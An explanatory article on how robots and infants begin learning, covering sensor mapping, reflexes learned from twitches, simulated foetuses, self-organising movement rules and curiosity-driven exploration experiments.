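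The choice of measure can reverse the result. In the invented example above, C always equals 1 minus A, like the same sensor wired backwards. Knowing one reading gives the other, so the information distance between A and C is zero. When B reads 0.3, A could be either 0.2 or 0.3, so the information distance between A and B is half a bit. C is therefore closer to A under the information metric, although B is closer by average difference.

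The robot dog sat facing two cluttered desks and moved only its head. Olsson and colleagues reduced its camera image to 100 points, which the program received as unlabelled signals 20 times a second. From 6,000 frames, recorded over five minutes of random head movements, the program reconstructed the square arrangement of the points. Its error was 0.051, compared with an average of about 0.52 for a random arrangement. A recognisable map appeared within the first 1,000 frames. The method still worked when some points measured only red light, others only green and others only blue.

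The program then tried eight head movements, 50 times each, and recorded the average image flow for each. To test what it had learned, the team projected a moving picture onto a wall. The robot had to pick the head movement whose flow was most similar to the picture's, which is a first step towards tracking an object with its eyes. Guessing would succeed one time in eight. The robot was right in 75–80% of trials using two frames and in 90–94% using ten.

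As Olsson and colleagues point out, the metric they used to make the map doesn't require neighbouring sensors to have similar values. But they then measured flow with a standard computer-vision algorithm that assumes brightness varies smoothly across an image. They left open how to measure flow across sensors of different colours.

In earlier work, the same group put a robot in surroundings with only vertical edges. All the sensors in a column gave identical readings, so the robot had no information showing that they were in different places. The map spread out correctly after the robot moved to normal surroundings.

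### From signals to places and objects

*Bootstrap learning of foundational representations* (Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, 2006) combines the 1997 program with three later ones. In this paper, "bootstrap learning" means a lattice of learning tasks in which weak, general methods produce what stronger, more specialised methods need. The term therefore covers the whole course of learning, not just its start.

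They acknowledge that the 1997 program relied on background knowledge about sensors and control. Their second program, SODA, replaces much of that knowledge with more general methods. While exploring, the robot builds up a set of typical sensor readings. It then learns to move until its current input best matches a different typical reading, and to adjust its position until the match is as close as possible. The positions it reaches this way become its landmarks. In a simulated navigation task, nine of these move-and-adjust actions could replace a route of about 300 small movements.

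The third program recognises places, which is difficult because two places may look alike and the same place may look different at different times of day. It first sorts images into rough clusters, which may each contain several places. The robot's record of its movements then shows which place each image came from, and the program uses these matches to learn the small details that distinguish similar places. It reached 100% accuracy with real sensors in two environments, one of them an office corridor.

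The fourth program finds objects using a robot's laser range sensor. It divides the floor into cells and records which are empty. If the sensor later detects something in a cell that was once clearly empty, it must have moved there. The program clusters such readings, follows each cluster over time and stores its shape if the shape is stable. Unlike a toy in Drescher's grid world, an object here keeps its identity as it moves. However, the researchers supplied the grid of cells and only sketched how a robot might learn it.

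Kuipers and colleagues also assembled the lattice themselves. For each project, they chose a learning target, guided by what people evidently manage to learn, and then looked for a method that would reach it. They consider it secondary whether a particular piece of learning happens through evolution or within an individual's lifetime. But that distinction is essential to the question of what an agent must start with, because anything learned through evolution is already part of the starting state.

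### What the robots were given

All these programs start with something built in, even though their signals are unlabelled. Pierce and Kuipers, for example, say that their agent has built-in knowledge of basic mathematics, statistics and control theory.

| Built-in assumption | Example | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Signals vary smoothly | Neighbouring distance sensors read alike | Learning rule |
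| A particular distance measure | Average difference, or the information metric | Learning rule |
| A fixed order of tasks | Sensor layout first, motor effects second | Bootstrapping algorithm, if a preset schedule controls it |
| Random movement | A new motor command every second | Bootstrapping algorithm, if it stops once learning is under way |
| Safe movement | Limits on how far the dog turns its head | Body or reflexes |

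Smoothness and the distance measure are inductive biases that remain useful after learning begins. A robot that kept using them could redraw its map after a sensor broke.

It is less clear whether the order of tasks is built in. Pierce and Kuipers decided how long the robot should babble before each step, which amounts to a start-up schedule. But most of the order follows from the tasks themselves, since a program can't measure motion across a ring before it has found the ring. They suggest that each step could output a confidence estimate with its results. Later steps could then start once their input was reliable, without a schedule.

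Random movement comes closest to a bootstrapping algorithm, because it produces the first data and learned behaviour then largely replaces it. In the 1997 program, though, the robot still wanders at random when no learned behaviour applies, and occasionally even when one does. A designer could equally well leave random movement on permanently, or have the robot choose its movements by how interesting their results are.

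Neither 1997 robot had any reflexes, which counts against the idea that learning must start from them. But both robots were simulated, so hitting a wall did no damage. Pierce and Kuipers note that a physical robot would need something like a built-in tendency to avoid obstacles. Olsson and colleagues restricted their robot dog's head movements because its neck broke more often than any other part. Such protections resemble Serov's survival reflexes. They prevent damage while the robot babbles, but it would start babbling without them.

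## Are reflexes built in, or learned before birth?

A reflex that a baby has at birth could be a product of earlier learning, so Piaget's first schemas and Serov's survival reflexes may not be where learning starts, even though both are present at birth. Marques, Imtiaz and colleagues (2013), in *Self-organization of reflexive behavior from spontaneous motor activity*, note that researchers used to consider a behaviour innate if it was present shortly after birth. Human foetuses, however, move from about the eighth week of pregnancy. Ultrasound studies indicate that they start before the spinal reflex arc, the pathway from a sensor through the spinal cord to a muscle, is complete.

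The first movements therefore can't be spinal reflexes. If those movements also help to build the reflexes, then learning begins before birth, and something other than reflexes starts it.

### Twitches during sleep

Human newborns sleep up to 16 hours a day and spend about half that time in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, according to *Do twitching and twitch-spindle coupling differ between N2 and N3 sleep*. During REM sleep their limbs, fingers and faces twitch. In *REM-sleep twitching in adults and the maintenance of specialized sensorimotor systems*, Blumberg, Myroth and colleagues (2026) argue that these twitches help the infant nervous system develop. Many researchers had thought the twitches were dream movements leaking past the mechanism that keeps a sleeper still. The brainstem produces each twitch while the muscles are otherwise slack, so the brain can match the command with the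 sensation that follows. Blumberg and colleagues compare twitches to the test pulses an engineer sends through a circuit.

Most of the evidence comes from young rats. The review *Sleep as a driver of pre- and postnatal brain development* puts a rat's brain ten days after birth at about the same stage as a full-term human newborn's, so we can learn something about human foetuses from experiments on younger pups. In *Gating of reafference in the external cuneate nucleus during self-generated movements*, researchers recorded from the sensorimotor cortex of pups aged eight to ten days as they slept and woke. A forelimb twitch during sleep triggered a burst of activity there about a tenth of a second later, while movements made awake triggered almost none.

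*Developmental 'awakening' of primary motor cortex to the sensory consequences of movement* found that motor cortex neurons began responding to waking movements on day 11. None of the 757 neurons studied showed the peak in activity before a movement that would suggest they caused it. At this age, the motor cortex receives sensory feedback from movements produced by older parts of the brain.

These recordings show that twitches supply the brain with input, but not that they shape reflexes. *Spontaneous muscle twitches during sleep guide spinal self-organization* (Petersson, Waldenström Ellervik and colleagues, 2003) tested more directly whether they do, using the withdrawal reflex, which pulls a body part away from something harmful. In a computer simulation, twitches and a simple learning rule were enough to tune the reflex. In young rats, touch feedback from sleep twitches predictably changed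 how the animals turned sensations into movements.

Human reflexes also change after birth. Marques and colleagues cite evidence that stretching a newborn's muscle excites both that muscle and the opposing one. The connections to the opposing muscle later disappear.

Blumberg and colleagues think twitching continues into adulthood, whereas a start-up process should stop once the body is working. They think it continues mostly in the body parts an animal uses to explore, such as a rat's whiskers or a raccoon's hands. Much of their evidence is short videos from sites such as YouTube and Reddit, and nobody has yet measured adult twitching systematically across the body. They also describe an experiment in which adults wore prisms that narrowed their field of view to five degrees, which limited their eye movements during the day. Their eyes moved more during sleep, and the increase faded over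 the following nights. Twitching looks more like a permanent method of calibration that the brain uses most heavily in infancy.

### From twitches to reflexes in a simulated leg

Marques and colleagues tested whether twitches could produce reflexes from nothing. They simulated a pair of human legs, each with one muscle that bends the hip and one that straightens it. Every muscle had a sensor for its length and another for its force. The four muscles and eight sensors allowed 32 possible connections, which all started at zero.

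The program picked a muscle at random, contracted it for one second, and let the legs settle for 20 seconds before the next twitch. It then set the connection from each sensor to each muscle by the rule

connection = −η × sum over time of (activation of the muscle × rate of change of the sensor)

where η is a scaling factor. The important part is the minus sign. If a sensor's reading falls when a muscle contracts, the connection becomes positive, and a later rise in that reading will make the muscle contract. The muscle will then push the reading back down.

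Here is an invented example that leaves out the scaling. A muscle contracts with an activation of 2 for three time steps.

| Sensor | Change at each step | Connection to the muscle | Resulting reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The muscle's own length | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | +0.6 | If something stretches the muscle, it contracts |
| The opposing muscle's length | +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | −0.6 | If something stretches the opposing muscle, this one relaxes |
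| The muscle's own force | +0.1, 0, 0 | −0.2 | If the force rises sharply, the muscle relaxes |

Three well-known spinal reflexes appeared in the simulation: the stretch (or myotatic) reflex, reciprocal inhibition and the reverse myotatic reflex. Twelve of the 32 connections remained, and the others were about a thousand times weaker. When an outside force stretched the hip-bending muscle, that muscle contracted and the opposing muscle stayed relaxed. The reverse myotatic reflex, which responds to muscle force, had little effect on the movement.

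The method also worked with eight muscles after 60 twitches, and with sensor delays of up to 0.9 seconds. It failed with a one-second delay because the sensor signal arrived after the twitch had ended.

The team also added small outside tugs on the legs at random moments. When the chance of a tug at each time step rose above 10%, the program began to form false connections. At 20%, it connected sensors in the right leg to muscles in the left, although neither leg could affect the other. Marques and colleagues take this as support for the idea that a sheltered place such as the womb helps reflexes to form properly.

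Another experiment replaced the muscles with simulated motors that pulled on elastic cables. These motors don't let out their cables when they relax, so a contraction on one side also raises the force on the other. The program formed extra connections to match. An engineer who copied human reflexes into a robot with such motors would have left out these connections.

The simulated legs therefore started without reflexes and acquired them, but the learning rule partly determined what they learned. If the rule had a plus sign instead of a minus, a stretched muscle would relax and let the stretch go further. The minus sign builds in a general tendency to oppose disturbances, and the twitches determine which muscles can oppose which disturbance. The program also had a built-in schedule of twitching first and then using its reflexes. It is therefore a bootstrapping algorithm in the strict sense,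 though it produces reflexes rather than consisting of them.

Animals may rely more on their genes. The rule can turn an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one, which Marques and colleagues acknowledge real nerve cells can't do. In *A model for self-organization of sensorimotor function*, Enander, Loeb and Jörntell (2022) mention the suggestion that the spinal cord's wiring comes from its many genetically distinct types of cell, but develop a self-organising model instead. *Generating variability from motor primitives during infant locomotor development*, which followed 18 infants from about four days after birth until they began to walk, found that newborns' leg movements already combine a small number of basic patterns. This fits either explanation, because the infants had already been moving for months before birth.

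### Simulated foetuses

Researchers can't experimentally interfere with a human foetus's movements, so a group at the University of Tokyo simulated them. Kuniyoshi and Sangawa (2006), in *Early motor development from partially ordered neural-body dynamics*, proposed that early movement comes from chaotic oscillators, sources of irregular rhythm that influence one another through the body. When one muscle contracts, it changes the length of others, and their sensors pass the change on to other oscillators. *Chaotic itinerancy within the coupled dynamics* describes the simulated body, with 198 muscles and a sense of touch. In the simulated womb, the body settled into one ordered movement for a while, then switched to another, without a plan for either.

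The details of the body mattered. JST's *infant simulator*, a project page from Japan's science funding agency, describes a later experiment that compared a human-like distribution of touch sensors with sensors spread evenly over the skin. The foetus with the human-like distribution developed its movements in a human-like order.

*An Embodied Brain Model of the Human Foetus* (Yamada, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2016) presents a much more detailed version, based on a foetus at 32 weeks. It has 390 muscles, 3,000 touch receptors and a cortex of 2.6 million neurons with 5.3 billion connections. The large-scale wiring of the cortex comes from brain scans of 15 preterm infants. A connection between two excitatory neurons grows stronger when the first tends to fire just before the second, and weaker when it fires just after.

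The team compared a foetus in a simulated womb with an identical one lying on a flat, hard bed. Each learned for 1,000 seconds, and the team ran each condition five times. More areas of cortex responded to a single body part in the womb condition. Among areas that responded to the sense of muscle position and movement, 21.1% needed input from several body parts at once in the womb condition and 32.0% in the bed condition.

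Yamada and colleagues traced the difference to the sensory signals. In the womb, fluid and membrane press on a whole limb at once, so touch sensors on the same limb give similar readings. On the bed, a kick changes how the rest of the body presses against the surface, which mixes up signals from different limbs. The team then put both trained brains into a newborn's body and moved its right arm in front of its eyes. The brain trained in the womb had more areas that responded specifically to sight and body sensation together.

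This supports the idea that learning before birth prepares for learning after it. It doesn't show that reflexes are learned, because the simulated spinal cord had oscillators and basic reflex loops from the start, and only the cortex changed. The simulation also needed random signals to the motor neurons at the beginning, after which feedback from the muscles kept the body moving. Something has to supply this brief input, but it hardly counts as an algorithm.

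### What real infants do

Kanazawa, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Open-ended movements structure sensorimotor information in early human development*, looked for similar patterns in living infants. They filmed 12 newborns less than ten days old and ten three-month-olds for 60 seconds each, using 12 infrared cameras to track 51 markers on each infant's body. The infants were awake and calm, and nobody gave them anything to respond to. The researchers then used a computer model of an infant's body to estimate the activity and sensory feedback of 144 muscles, which gave 288 signals per infant.

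The team tested whether earlier values of one signal helped predict another. When muscle activity predicts later sensation, the infant may be producing the sensation by moving. When sensation predicts later muscle activity, the infant may be responding to it, as in a reflex. The three-month-olds had more of the first pattern between different limbs, and less of the second, than the newborns. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that primitive reflexes were fading while the infants began to anticipate the results of their own movements.

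The older infants' movements were also more orderly over time. The team sorted the relations among the signals into 12 recurring states. Newborns stayed in a state for an average of 3.35 to 4.35 seconds, and three-month-olds for 2.72 to 3.35 seconds (95% confidence intervals). Only the three-month-olds changed states in an order that differed from random. They also shared more sequences with one another than newborns did.

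The study compared two groups of infants rather than following one group over time, and it estimated muscle activity instead of measuring it. It can't show that the movements caused the changes, since the nervous system was maturing anyway. The evidence for one of its more striking claims, that infants pursue new experiences, is also weak. The claim is based on the finding that connections that were rare in newborns tended to be more common at three months. But connections that measured too low by chance in the newborns would tend to measure higher in the older group, so some of this pattern would appear even if nothing had changed.

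### Coordinated movement without reflexes, goals or rewards

Twitching and babbling produce random movements, but a complicated body has too many possible movements to explore at random. Der and Martius (2015), in *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, consider a humanoid robot with 18 motors, each set to one of five values 50 times a second. This robot has 5⁹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶²⁹, possible one-second movements. Der and Martius propose a rule that uses no random numbers and lets the body narrow down the possibilities.

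Their controller is a single layer of artificial neurons. Each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. The weights keep changing while the robot moves:

τ × (rate of change of C) = m × s − C

C is the connection from one sensor to one motor, s is how fast that sensor's reading is changing, and τ sets the pace of learning. The unusual term, m, is the change in the motor command that would account for the sensor readings a moment later, whether or not the motor caused them. The robot computes m with an inverse model, which converts sensor changes back into motor commands.

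Suppose the robot tips over, so that its knee bends at a rate of 0.2 and its hip then bends at a rate of 0.3. Neither motor caused this, but the inverse model still maps the hip's movement to a change of 0.3 in the hip's motor command, as if the motor had caused it. Multiplying this change by the knee's rate gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the connection from the knee's sensor to the hip's motor starts to grow. The next time the knee bends, the hip's motor will help the hip follow. Der and Martius describe the principle as "chaining together what changes together".

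The rule's "− C" term makes a connection fade unless new movements renew it. The program also rescales the connections to a fixed overall strength, so even slight early movements can grow into large ones. A pattern of movement survives if it produces the sensor changes that renew its own connections. The body and its surroundings determine which patterns can do this, which is why the surviving movements look coordinated.

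In one simulation, the humanoid started upright just above the ground, with every connection at zero. It fell, and the impact moved its joints and produced the first learning signal. Small movements grew into hip swaying and, after various other patterns, into crawling. It mostly crawled forwards, because its lower legs get in the way of crawling backwards. When Der and Martius fixed its hands to the cranks of a wheel, it began to turn the wheel, but only if the wheel was heavy enough for its momentum to push back on the humanoid's arms.

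They also tried a simpler rule that replaces m with the actual change in the motor command. A robot using this rule couldn't start, since without sending commands it had nothing to learn from. Even with working connections from another run, it settled into a single pattern and stayed there after a strong push, whereas a robot with the full rule changed its behaviour.

Der and Martius conclude that early development may not need curiosity, goals or rewards. They have good evidence for this in the case of movement, but their controller needed several other things. These included a suitable overall strength and an outside disturbance to get a robot moving from perfect rest. The controller also needed a rough pairing of sensors with motors. In the humanoid, each joint's sensor was paired with the motor of the same joint, whereas Pierce and Kuipers's program had to learn this kind of pairing itself.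 A six-legged robot usually swayed or jumped on the spot. It walked after Der and Martius gave it delayed sensor signals and edited its inverse model by hand to favour certain relations between the legs.

The controller also doesn't retain the movements it finds. Crawling lasts until something disturbs it, and the new connections then overwrite the old ones. Der and Martius could restore a movement by saving and reloading its connections, but the robot couldn't do this itself. It has nothing like a schema that it could use later for a purpose. *DEP-RL* (2022) uses the rule only to explore what a body with many muscles can do, while a separate program learns from rewards which movements are useful.

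### Practice for senses that aren't yet in use

The nervous system also produces its own input for senses that aren't yet receiving any from outside. Before a young mammal's eyes open, waves of activity sweep across its retinas. Only neighbouring cells fire together, so the waves contain information about the retina's layout. Pierce and Kuipers's program used the same regularity to map a robot's sensors, but the robot had to drive around a room to collect the data.

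Pure noise has no such pattern, but it can still help an artificial network learn. In *Pretraining with Random Noise for Fast and Robust Learning without Weight Transport*, Cheon, Lee and Paik (2024) studied networks that send error signals backwards through fixed, random connections. Such a network usually learns slowly at first, because its forward connections must align with the backward ones before the error signals are very useful. Training on random inputs with random labels aligned them in advance. The network then learned real data about as fast as one trained by backpropagation, the standard method.

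Noise contains no facts about the world, so the benefit must come from preparing the network. This preparation is a separate process that runs before the first experience, which makes it a better candidate for a bootstrapping algorithm than any reflex. But it isn't necessary for learning, since networks without it also learned, only more slowly.

### The case for giving a robot its reflexes

A newborn foal is easy prey until it can walk, and a robot is of little use to its owner if it takes weeks to learn. To find out how animals learn to walk, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Stuttgart built a four-legged robot, Morti, with much of what it needed already built in. Science 2.0's *Morti The Robot Dog* (2022) reports that it learned to walk in about an hour.

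Morti is a robot the size of a dog. The program that acts as its spinal cord contains a central pattern generator. In animals, this is a network of neurons that produces rhythmic muscle contractions without input from the brain. The program also contains reflexes, which briefly adjust the rhythm when the robot stumbles. If it keeps stumbling, the rhythm itself has to change. A learning algorithm compares the signals from the feet with the expected signals and adjusts the pattern generator's settings. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial using a statistical estimate from the earlier ones.

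Morti's learning to walk in an hour makes a practical case for built-in reflexes, but it doesn't show that learning requires them. Morti had to learn how to adjust an existing rhythm, whereas the simulated legs had to discover which muscles oppose each other, and Der and Martius's humanoid had to discover that it could crawl. A foal stands up soon after birth, but it has already had months in the womb to practise moving its legs.

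### What learned reflexes still need

| Part of the starting state | Marques's legs | Yamada's foetus | Der and Martius's humanoid | Morti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Two legs with opposing muscles | Human foetus at 32 weeks | Humanoid with 18 motors | Four-legged robot |
| Reflexes | None | Basic spinal loops | None | Built in |
| Drives | None | None | None | Matching expected signals from the feet |
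| Learning rules | Opposing whatever changes with a twitch | Strengthening connections between neurons that fire in sequence | Chaining together what changes together | Bayesian optimisation |
| First movements | Random twitches | A random push, then oscillators | A fall to the ground | A built-in rhythm |
| Timetable | Twitches first, then reflexes | None | None | None |
| Knowledge | None | Large-scale wiring of the cortex | Which sensor goes with which motor | Expected signals from the feet |

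Even without reflexes, each of these systems starts with a body, a source of movement, and connections that change as a result of movement. The body can do a lot by itself. *What do we learn about development from baby robots?* (Oudeyer, 2017) describes a pair of mechanical legs that the roboticist Tad McGeer built without a motor or a computer, and that could walk down a gentle slope. Oudeyer calls this gait neither innate nor learned, since the legs had no genes, no program and no way of learning. But McGeer had copied the geometry of human legs, so an engineer would still count the gait as part of the starting state.

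A moving body learns only if something in it registers the effects of its movements. *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior* (Fagard, Esseily and colleagues, 2018) traces infant behaviour to the foetus's spontaneous movements, but assumes an innate capacity to detect and remember their consequences. In the simulated legs, the minus-sign rule does this job.

Artificial agents therefore don't need reflexes to start learning, since the simulated legs and the humanoid both started without any. For animals, the evidence that reflexes are learned is strongest for the withdrawal reflex and a few other spinal reflexes. It fits the view Piaget had reached by 1966, that spontaneous rhythmic activity comes first and reflexes separate out of it. Nobody in this line of work has yet produced a sucking reflex or an orienting reflex from twitches. Serov could still argue that the orienting reflex is innate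 in animals, but an animal that twitches in its sleep is learning about its body before anything outside has caught its attention.

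## Is curiosity enough to set learning going?

Ramstad's version of Drescher's infant learned the effects of single movements by acting at random, but random action becomes much less useful as bodies and worlds grow more complex. If an event requires six particular actions in a row and an agent chooses among ten actions at each step, only one random sequence in a million will produce it. A teacher's rewards don't solve this problem, because the agent has to produce the right behaviour by chance before the teacher can reward it.

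Intrinsic motivation is one answer. The agent rewards itself, for example for how new a situation is or how fast it is learning, so it gets feedback from almost everything it does. Animals seem to have something similar. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) mentions that babies prefer a toy car that appears to pass through a solid wall to an ordinary toy, and that monkeys look longer at pictures they haven't seen before. The psychologist Robert White argued in 1959 that needs such as food, sex and safety can't explain why animals explore.

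### Five ways to compute curiosity

"Curiosity" can refer to several quantities, and the table gives a simple version of each. The formula for empowerment follows *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025).

| Reward | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1 / N | N is how many times the agent has met this situation |
| Prediction error | (prediction − outcome)² | How wrong the agent was |
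| Learning progress | earlier mean error − recent mean error | How much the agent's predictions have improved |
| Information gain | Σ after × log₂(after / before) | How far an observation has changed the probabilities the agent assigns |
| Empowerment | max over p(a) of Σ p(a) × p(s′ given a) × log₂[p(s′ given a) / p(s′)] | How much the agent's actions determine what happens next |

In the last formula, a is an action, s′ is the situation that follows it, and the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the available actions. If every action has the same effect, empowerment is zero. If four actions reliably lead to four different situations, empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

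### Three lamps

In this invented example, a robot has three lamps, each with a left and a right button.

- The robot has mastered the first lamp. The left button turns it on, the right button turns it off, and after 50 trials the robot predicts this perfectly.
- The second lamp is wired the other way round, and the robot is only on its third trial. Its confidence in the correct outcome started at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 with each trial, so it is now 0.7.
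- The third lamp comes on half the time, whichever button the robot presses. After 50 trials the robot gives it a probability of 0.5, which is the best possible prediction.

For the second lamp, the prediction error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. On the previous trial it was (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, so the learning progress is 0.07. After this trial the robot's confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.8, an information gain of 0.04 bits.

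| Reward | Mastered lamp | Learnable lamp | Random lamp | The robot picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.02 | Learnable |
| Prediction error | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | Random |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | Learnable |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.04 bits | 0 | Learnable |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.12 bits | 0 | Mastered |

A robot that seeks prediction error goes to the random lamp and stays there, because nothing it learns can bring the error below 0.25. The learnable lamp also gave an error of 0.25 on the first trial, but the reward for choosing it shrinks as the robot's predictions improve. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes how a real robot could get stuck in the same way by driving into a wall over and over, because it can't predict exactly how it will bounce.

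A robot rewarded for novelty avoids the trap here only because a lamp has just two states. If the third device were a screen showing static, every picture would be new, and the robot would never leave. A robot rewarded for empowerment prefers the lamp it already controls. One rewarded for learning progress or information gain chooses the learnable lamp and loses interest once it has mastered it.

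Rewarding learning progress can also fail if the program compares only the latest errors, regardless of activity. When the robot goes from the random lamp to the mastered one, its error drops from 0.25 to 0. The program will record this as progress of 0.25, more than three times the real progress on the learnable lamp, so the robot could collect rewards forever by switching back and forth. To avoid this, it has to compare its error on each activity with its earlier errors on the same activity, but nobody has told it which experiences belong to the same activity.

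### Dividing experience into regions

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's program, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, works out these activities as it goes along:

1. The robot stores every experience as a list of numbers: its sensor readings, the movement it made and the readings that followed.
2. At first, all experiences belong to a single region. When a region contains too many, the program splits it in two at some value of one sensor or motor setting. It chooses the split that leaves the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
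3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. In the experiments, the predictor simply looked up the most similar earlier experience.
4. A region's learning progress is its mean error 15 trials ago minus its mean error now. Each mean covers about 25 trials.
5. The robot considers a sample of possible movements and picks one from the region with the most progress. Typically, it ignores this rule 35% of the time and moves at random.

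The first test of the program used a simulated robot with two wheels, which had to predict its distance from a toy. The robot could also make sounds. One range of sounds made the toy move at random. A second made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero, and a third made it stand still, so the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds.

For the first 250 actions, the robot made each kind of sound equally often. It then concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, and later on those that made the toy stand still, while mostly avoiding those that made the toy move at random. Over 100 runs, it learned the effects of its wheel speeds about 2.6 times faster than a robot that always acted at random. The random robot was ahead at first because a third of its actions already involved the stationary toy, while the curious robot was still making the toy jump, which was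 easier to learn.

### The Playground Experiment

The main test used a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat. One toy was suitable for biting and another for hitting. The robot couldn't walk, but it had three ready-made movements, which it could combine:

- turning its head, with two settings for direction;
- hitting with a leg ("bashing"), with settings for strength and angle;
- crouching to bite in the direction it was facing, with a setting for depth.

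The robot also had three ready-made sensors, each either on or off. One detected black-and-white tags that the team had stuck on the toys, another detected something in its mouth, and the third detected something swinging in front of it. The robot had to discover how its movements affected these sensors. For example, to make a toy swing and detect the swinging, it had to hit and look in the right directions at the same time. Random movements would rarely achieve this.

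Each movement took about a second, and the toys came to rest before the robot moved again. The robot therefore never had to plan ahead or remember what it had done to a toy. Even so, one run took most of a day.

In a typical run, the robot's behaviour changed in this order:

1. It used all its movements equally often and rarely saw, bit or hit anything.
2. It stopped biting and hitting and just moved its head around.
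3. It bit in all directions.
4. It hit out, again without aiming at a particular toy.
5. It looked around one of the toys, which moved in and out of view.
6. It bit the toy that it could bite, often successfully, and later returned to this.
7. It hit the other toy, often successfully.

To see how typical this was, the team built a simulation from several thousand of the robot's recorded actions and ran it 200 times. The full progression, in which looking came first and both biting and hitting were unaimed before they were aimed, appeared in 34% of runs. In most runs, both skills went from unaimed to aimed, and biting came before hitting. Every run had a period of regular successful biting, and 78% had a period of regular successful hitting.

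Oudeyer and colleagues compare these changes to Piaget's assimilation and accommodation. When the robot bites in all directions, it applies one schema to everything, and when it starts to bite only the suitable toy, it has adjusted the schema. Unlike Drescher's program, theirs contains no explicit schemas.

In 2017, Oudeyer looked back on the experiment and emphasised that the engineer had programmed neither the activities nor their timing and order. He was right about the timing, but the engineers had written the biting and hitting movements and influenced the order. Looking has two settings, biting three and hitting four (counting the direction of the head where it matters), and the robot usually took them up in that order because activities with fewer settings are quicker to learn. The robot found for itself where each movement worked and when to move on to another. In *Discovering communication*,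 Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) applied the same idea to a robot surrounded by objects, some of which communicated, to explore whether children might discover communication through play.

### A robot that learns to follow instructions

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), measures the effect of adding curiosity to a robot that, unlike the Playground robot, had a task.

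Their simulated robot looks like a small truck crane. It has two wheels, an arm with two joints, 16 touch sensors and a camera of 16 by 16 pixels. It receives commands such as "push red pillar", which combine one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five objects, making 180 in all. The team trained it on 60 of these and tested it on the other 120.

The robot receives separate rewards for carrying out the command, for varied movements and for curiosity. The curiosity reward is an information gain. It increases with how much an observation changes the predictive network's probability distribution over the hidden causes of what the robot senses. The network learns to minimize this change, so a situation becomes less rewarding as the robot learns to predict it.

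| Training | Success on commands the robot had not trained on |
|---|---|
| Full curiosity, 60,000 rounds | 85.1% |
| No curiosity, 60,000 rounds | 41% |
| No curiosity, 120,000 rounds | 80.8% |

Each of the first two conditions used ten robots with different random starting points. News coverage in July 2026, including *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers* (Agarwal, 2026), reported that curiosity made the robots learn language twice as fast. This fairly describes the last row, where robots without curiosity nearly caught up after twice as much training. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity isn't strictly necessary for this kind of learning.

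Curiosity wasn't enough either. When the team cut the vocabulary so that only 48 commands were possible and again trained the robots on a third of them, success on the rest fell to 29%. Even with curiosity, these robots had too few examples to work out how the words combine.

The robots also had a lot of help. Whenever one achieved any goal, even the wrong one, a tutor's voice named what it had done. Under full curiosity, the robot was curious about this voice too. The team decided exactly what counted as success. To "watch" an object, for example, the robot had to face it to within 15 degrees, from 6 to 10 metres away, for six steps in a row.

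### Baby Sophia's hands

BabyBench is a set of tests for programs that control MIMo, a simulated infant with realistic physics. Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2025) tried in their entry, *Baby Sophia*, to get the infant to touch its own body and watch its own hands, as babies do in their first months.

MIMo has 17,175 touch sensors, too many for the program to explore one by one, so the team manually grouped them into 68 regions, 34 on each side of the body. The infant received 5 points the first time it ever touched a body part and 1 point for the first touch in each later episode. Repeated touches earned about half a point at first, nothing by the tenth, and a penalty after that, to keep the infant from touching the same place forever. The infant also earned bonuses for reaching a new place with a particular hand, touching many different parts, and using both hands about equally.

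The infant trained for eight million steps, always starting in the same pose for the first half and in random poses for the second. It learned to touch 32 of 34 body parts. With the same rewards and amount of training, it reached only 26 if it always started in the same pose and 24 if it always started in a random one. The improvement therefore came from a curriculum that the designers chose.

The infant first made random movements for 10,000 steps to learn what its hands looked like. The program tracked patches in the camera images and classed a patch as a hand if its motion matched the body's sense of its own movement closely enough. The infant then earned points for each hand that each eye could see, practising with one arm at a time before using both. In the final test, the left hand was in view of both eyes more than 98% of the time. The right hand was almost never visible, although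 seeing both hands with both eyes would have earned four times as much. The infant had settled on a behaviour that earned some points, and its random variations were too small to lead it to a better one.

Zarifis and colleagues describe the signals behind both behaviours as purely curiosity-based. The bonuses for new touches fit that description, but the points for visible hands do not, because the agent earns as much for its thousandth look at a hand as for its first, and because the designers decided that hands were worth looking at.

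### People and curious agents in the same game

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) compared artificial rewards with human curiosity in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*. Children, adults and AI agents played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft in which players collect materials, make tools, find food and fight off attackers.

In the 2025 preprint, 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or over played the game for up to 20 minutes, with no on-screen score and no instructions about what to achieve. The agents trained for a million steps each. One kind received a reward for novelty, another for visiting varied states, and a third for staying alive and reaching achievements. A fourth acted at random. The team trained 13 agents with each reward.

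They measured how varied each player's experience was by its entropy:

H = −Σ p(s) × log p(s)

where p(s) is the share of time spent in state s. They also measured information gain and empowerment. In the published version, Lidayan and colleagues found that people who scored higher on any of the three also tended to make more progress in the game. For children, the link was stronger for entropy and empowerment than for information gain. (In the preprint, information gain had shown no significant link.) In people and agents alike, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. They suggest that explorers do best to look for new states first and for control later.

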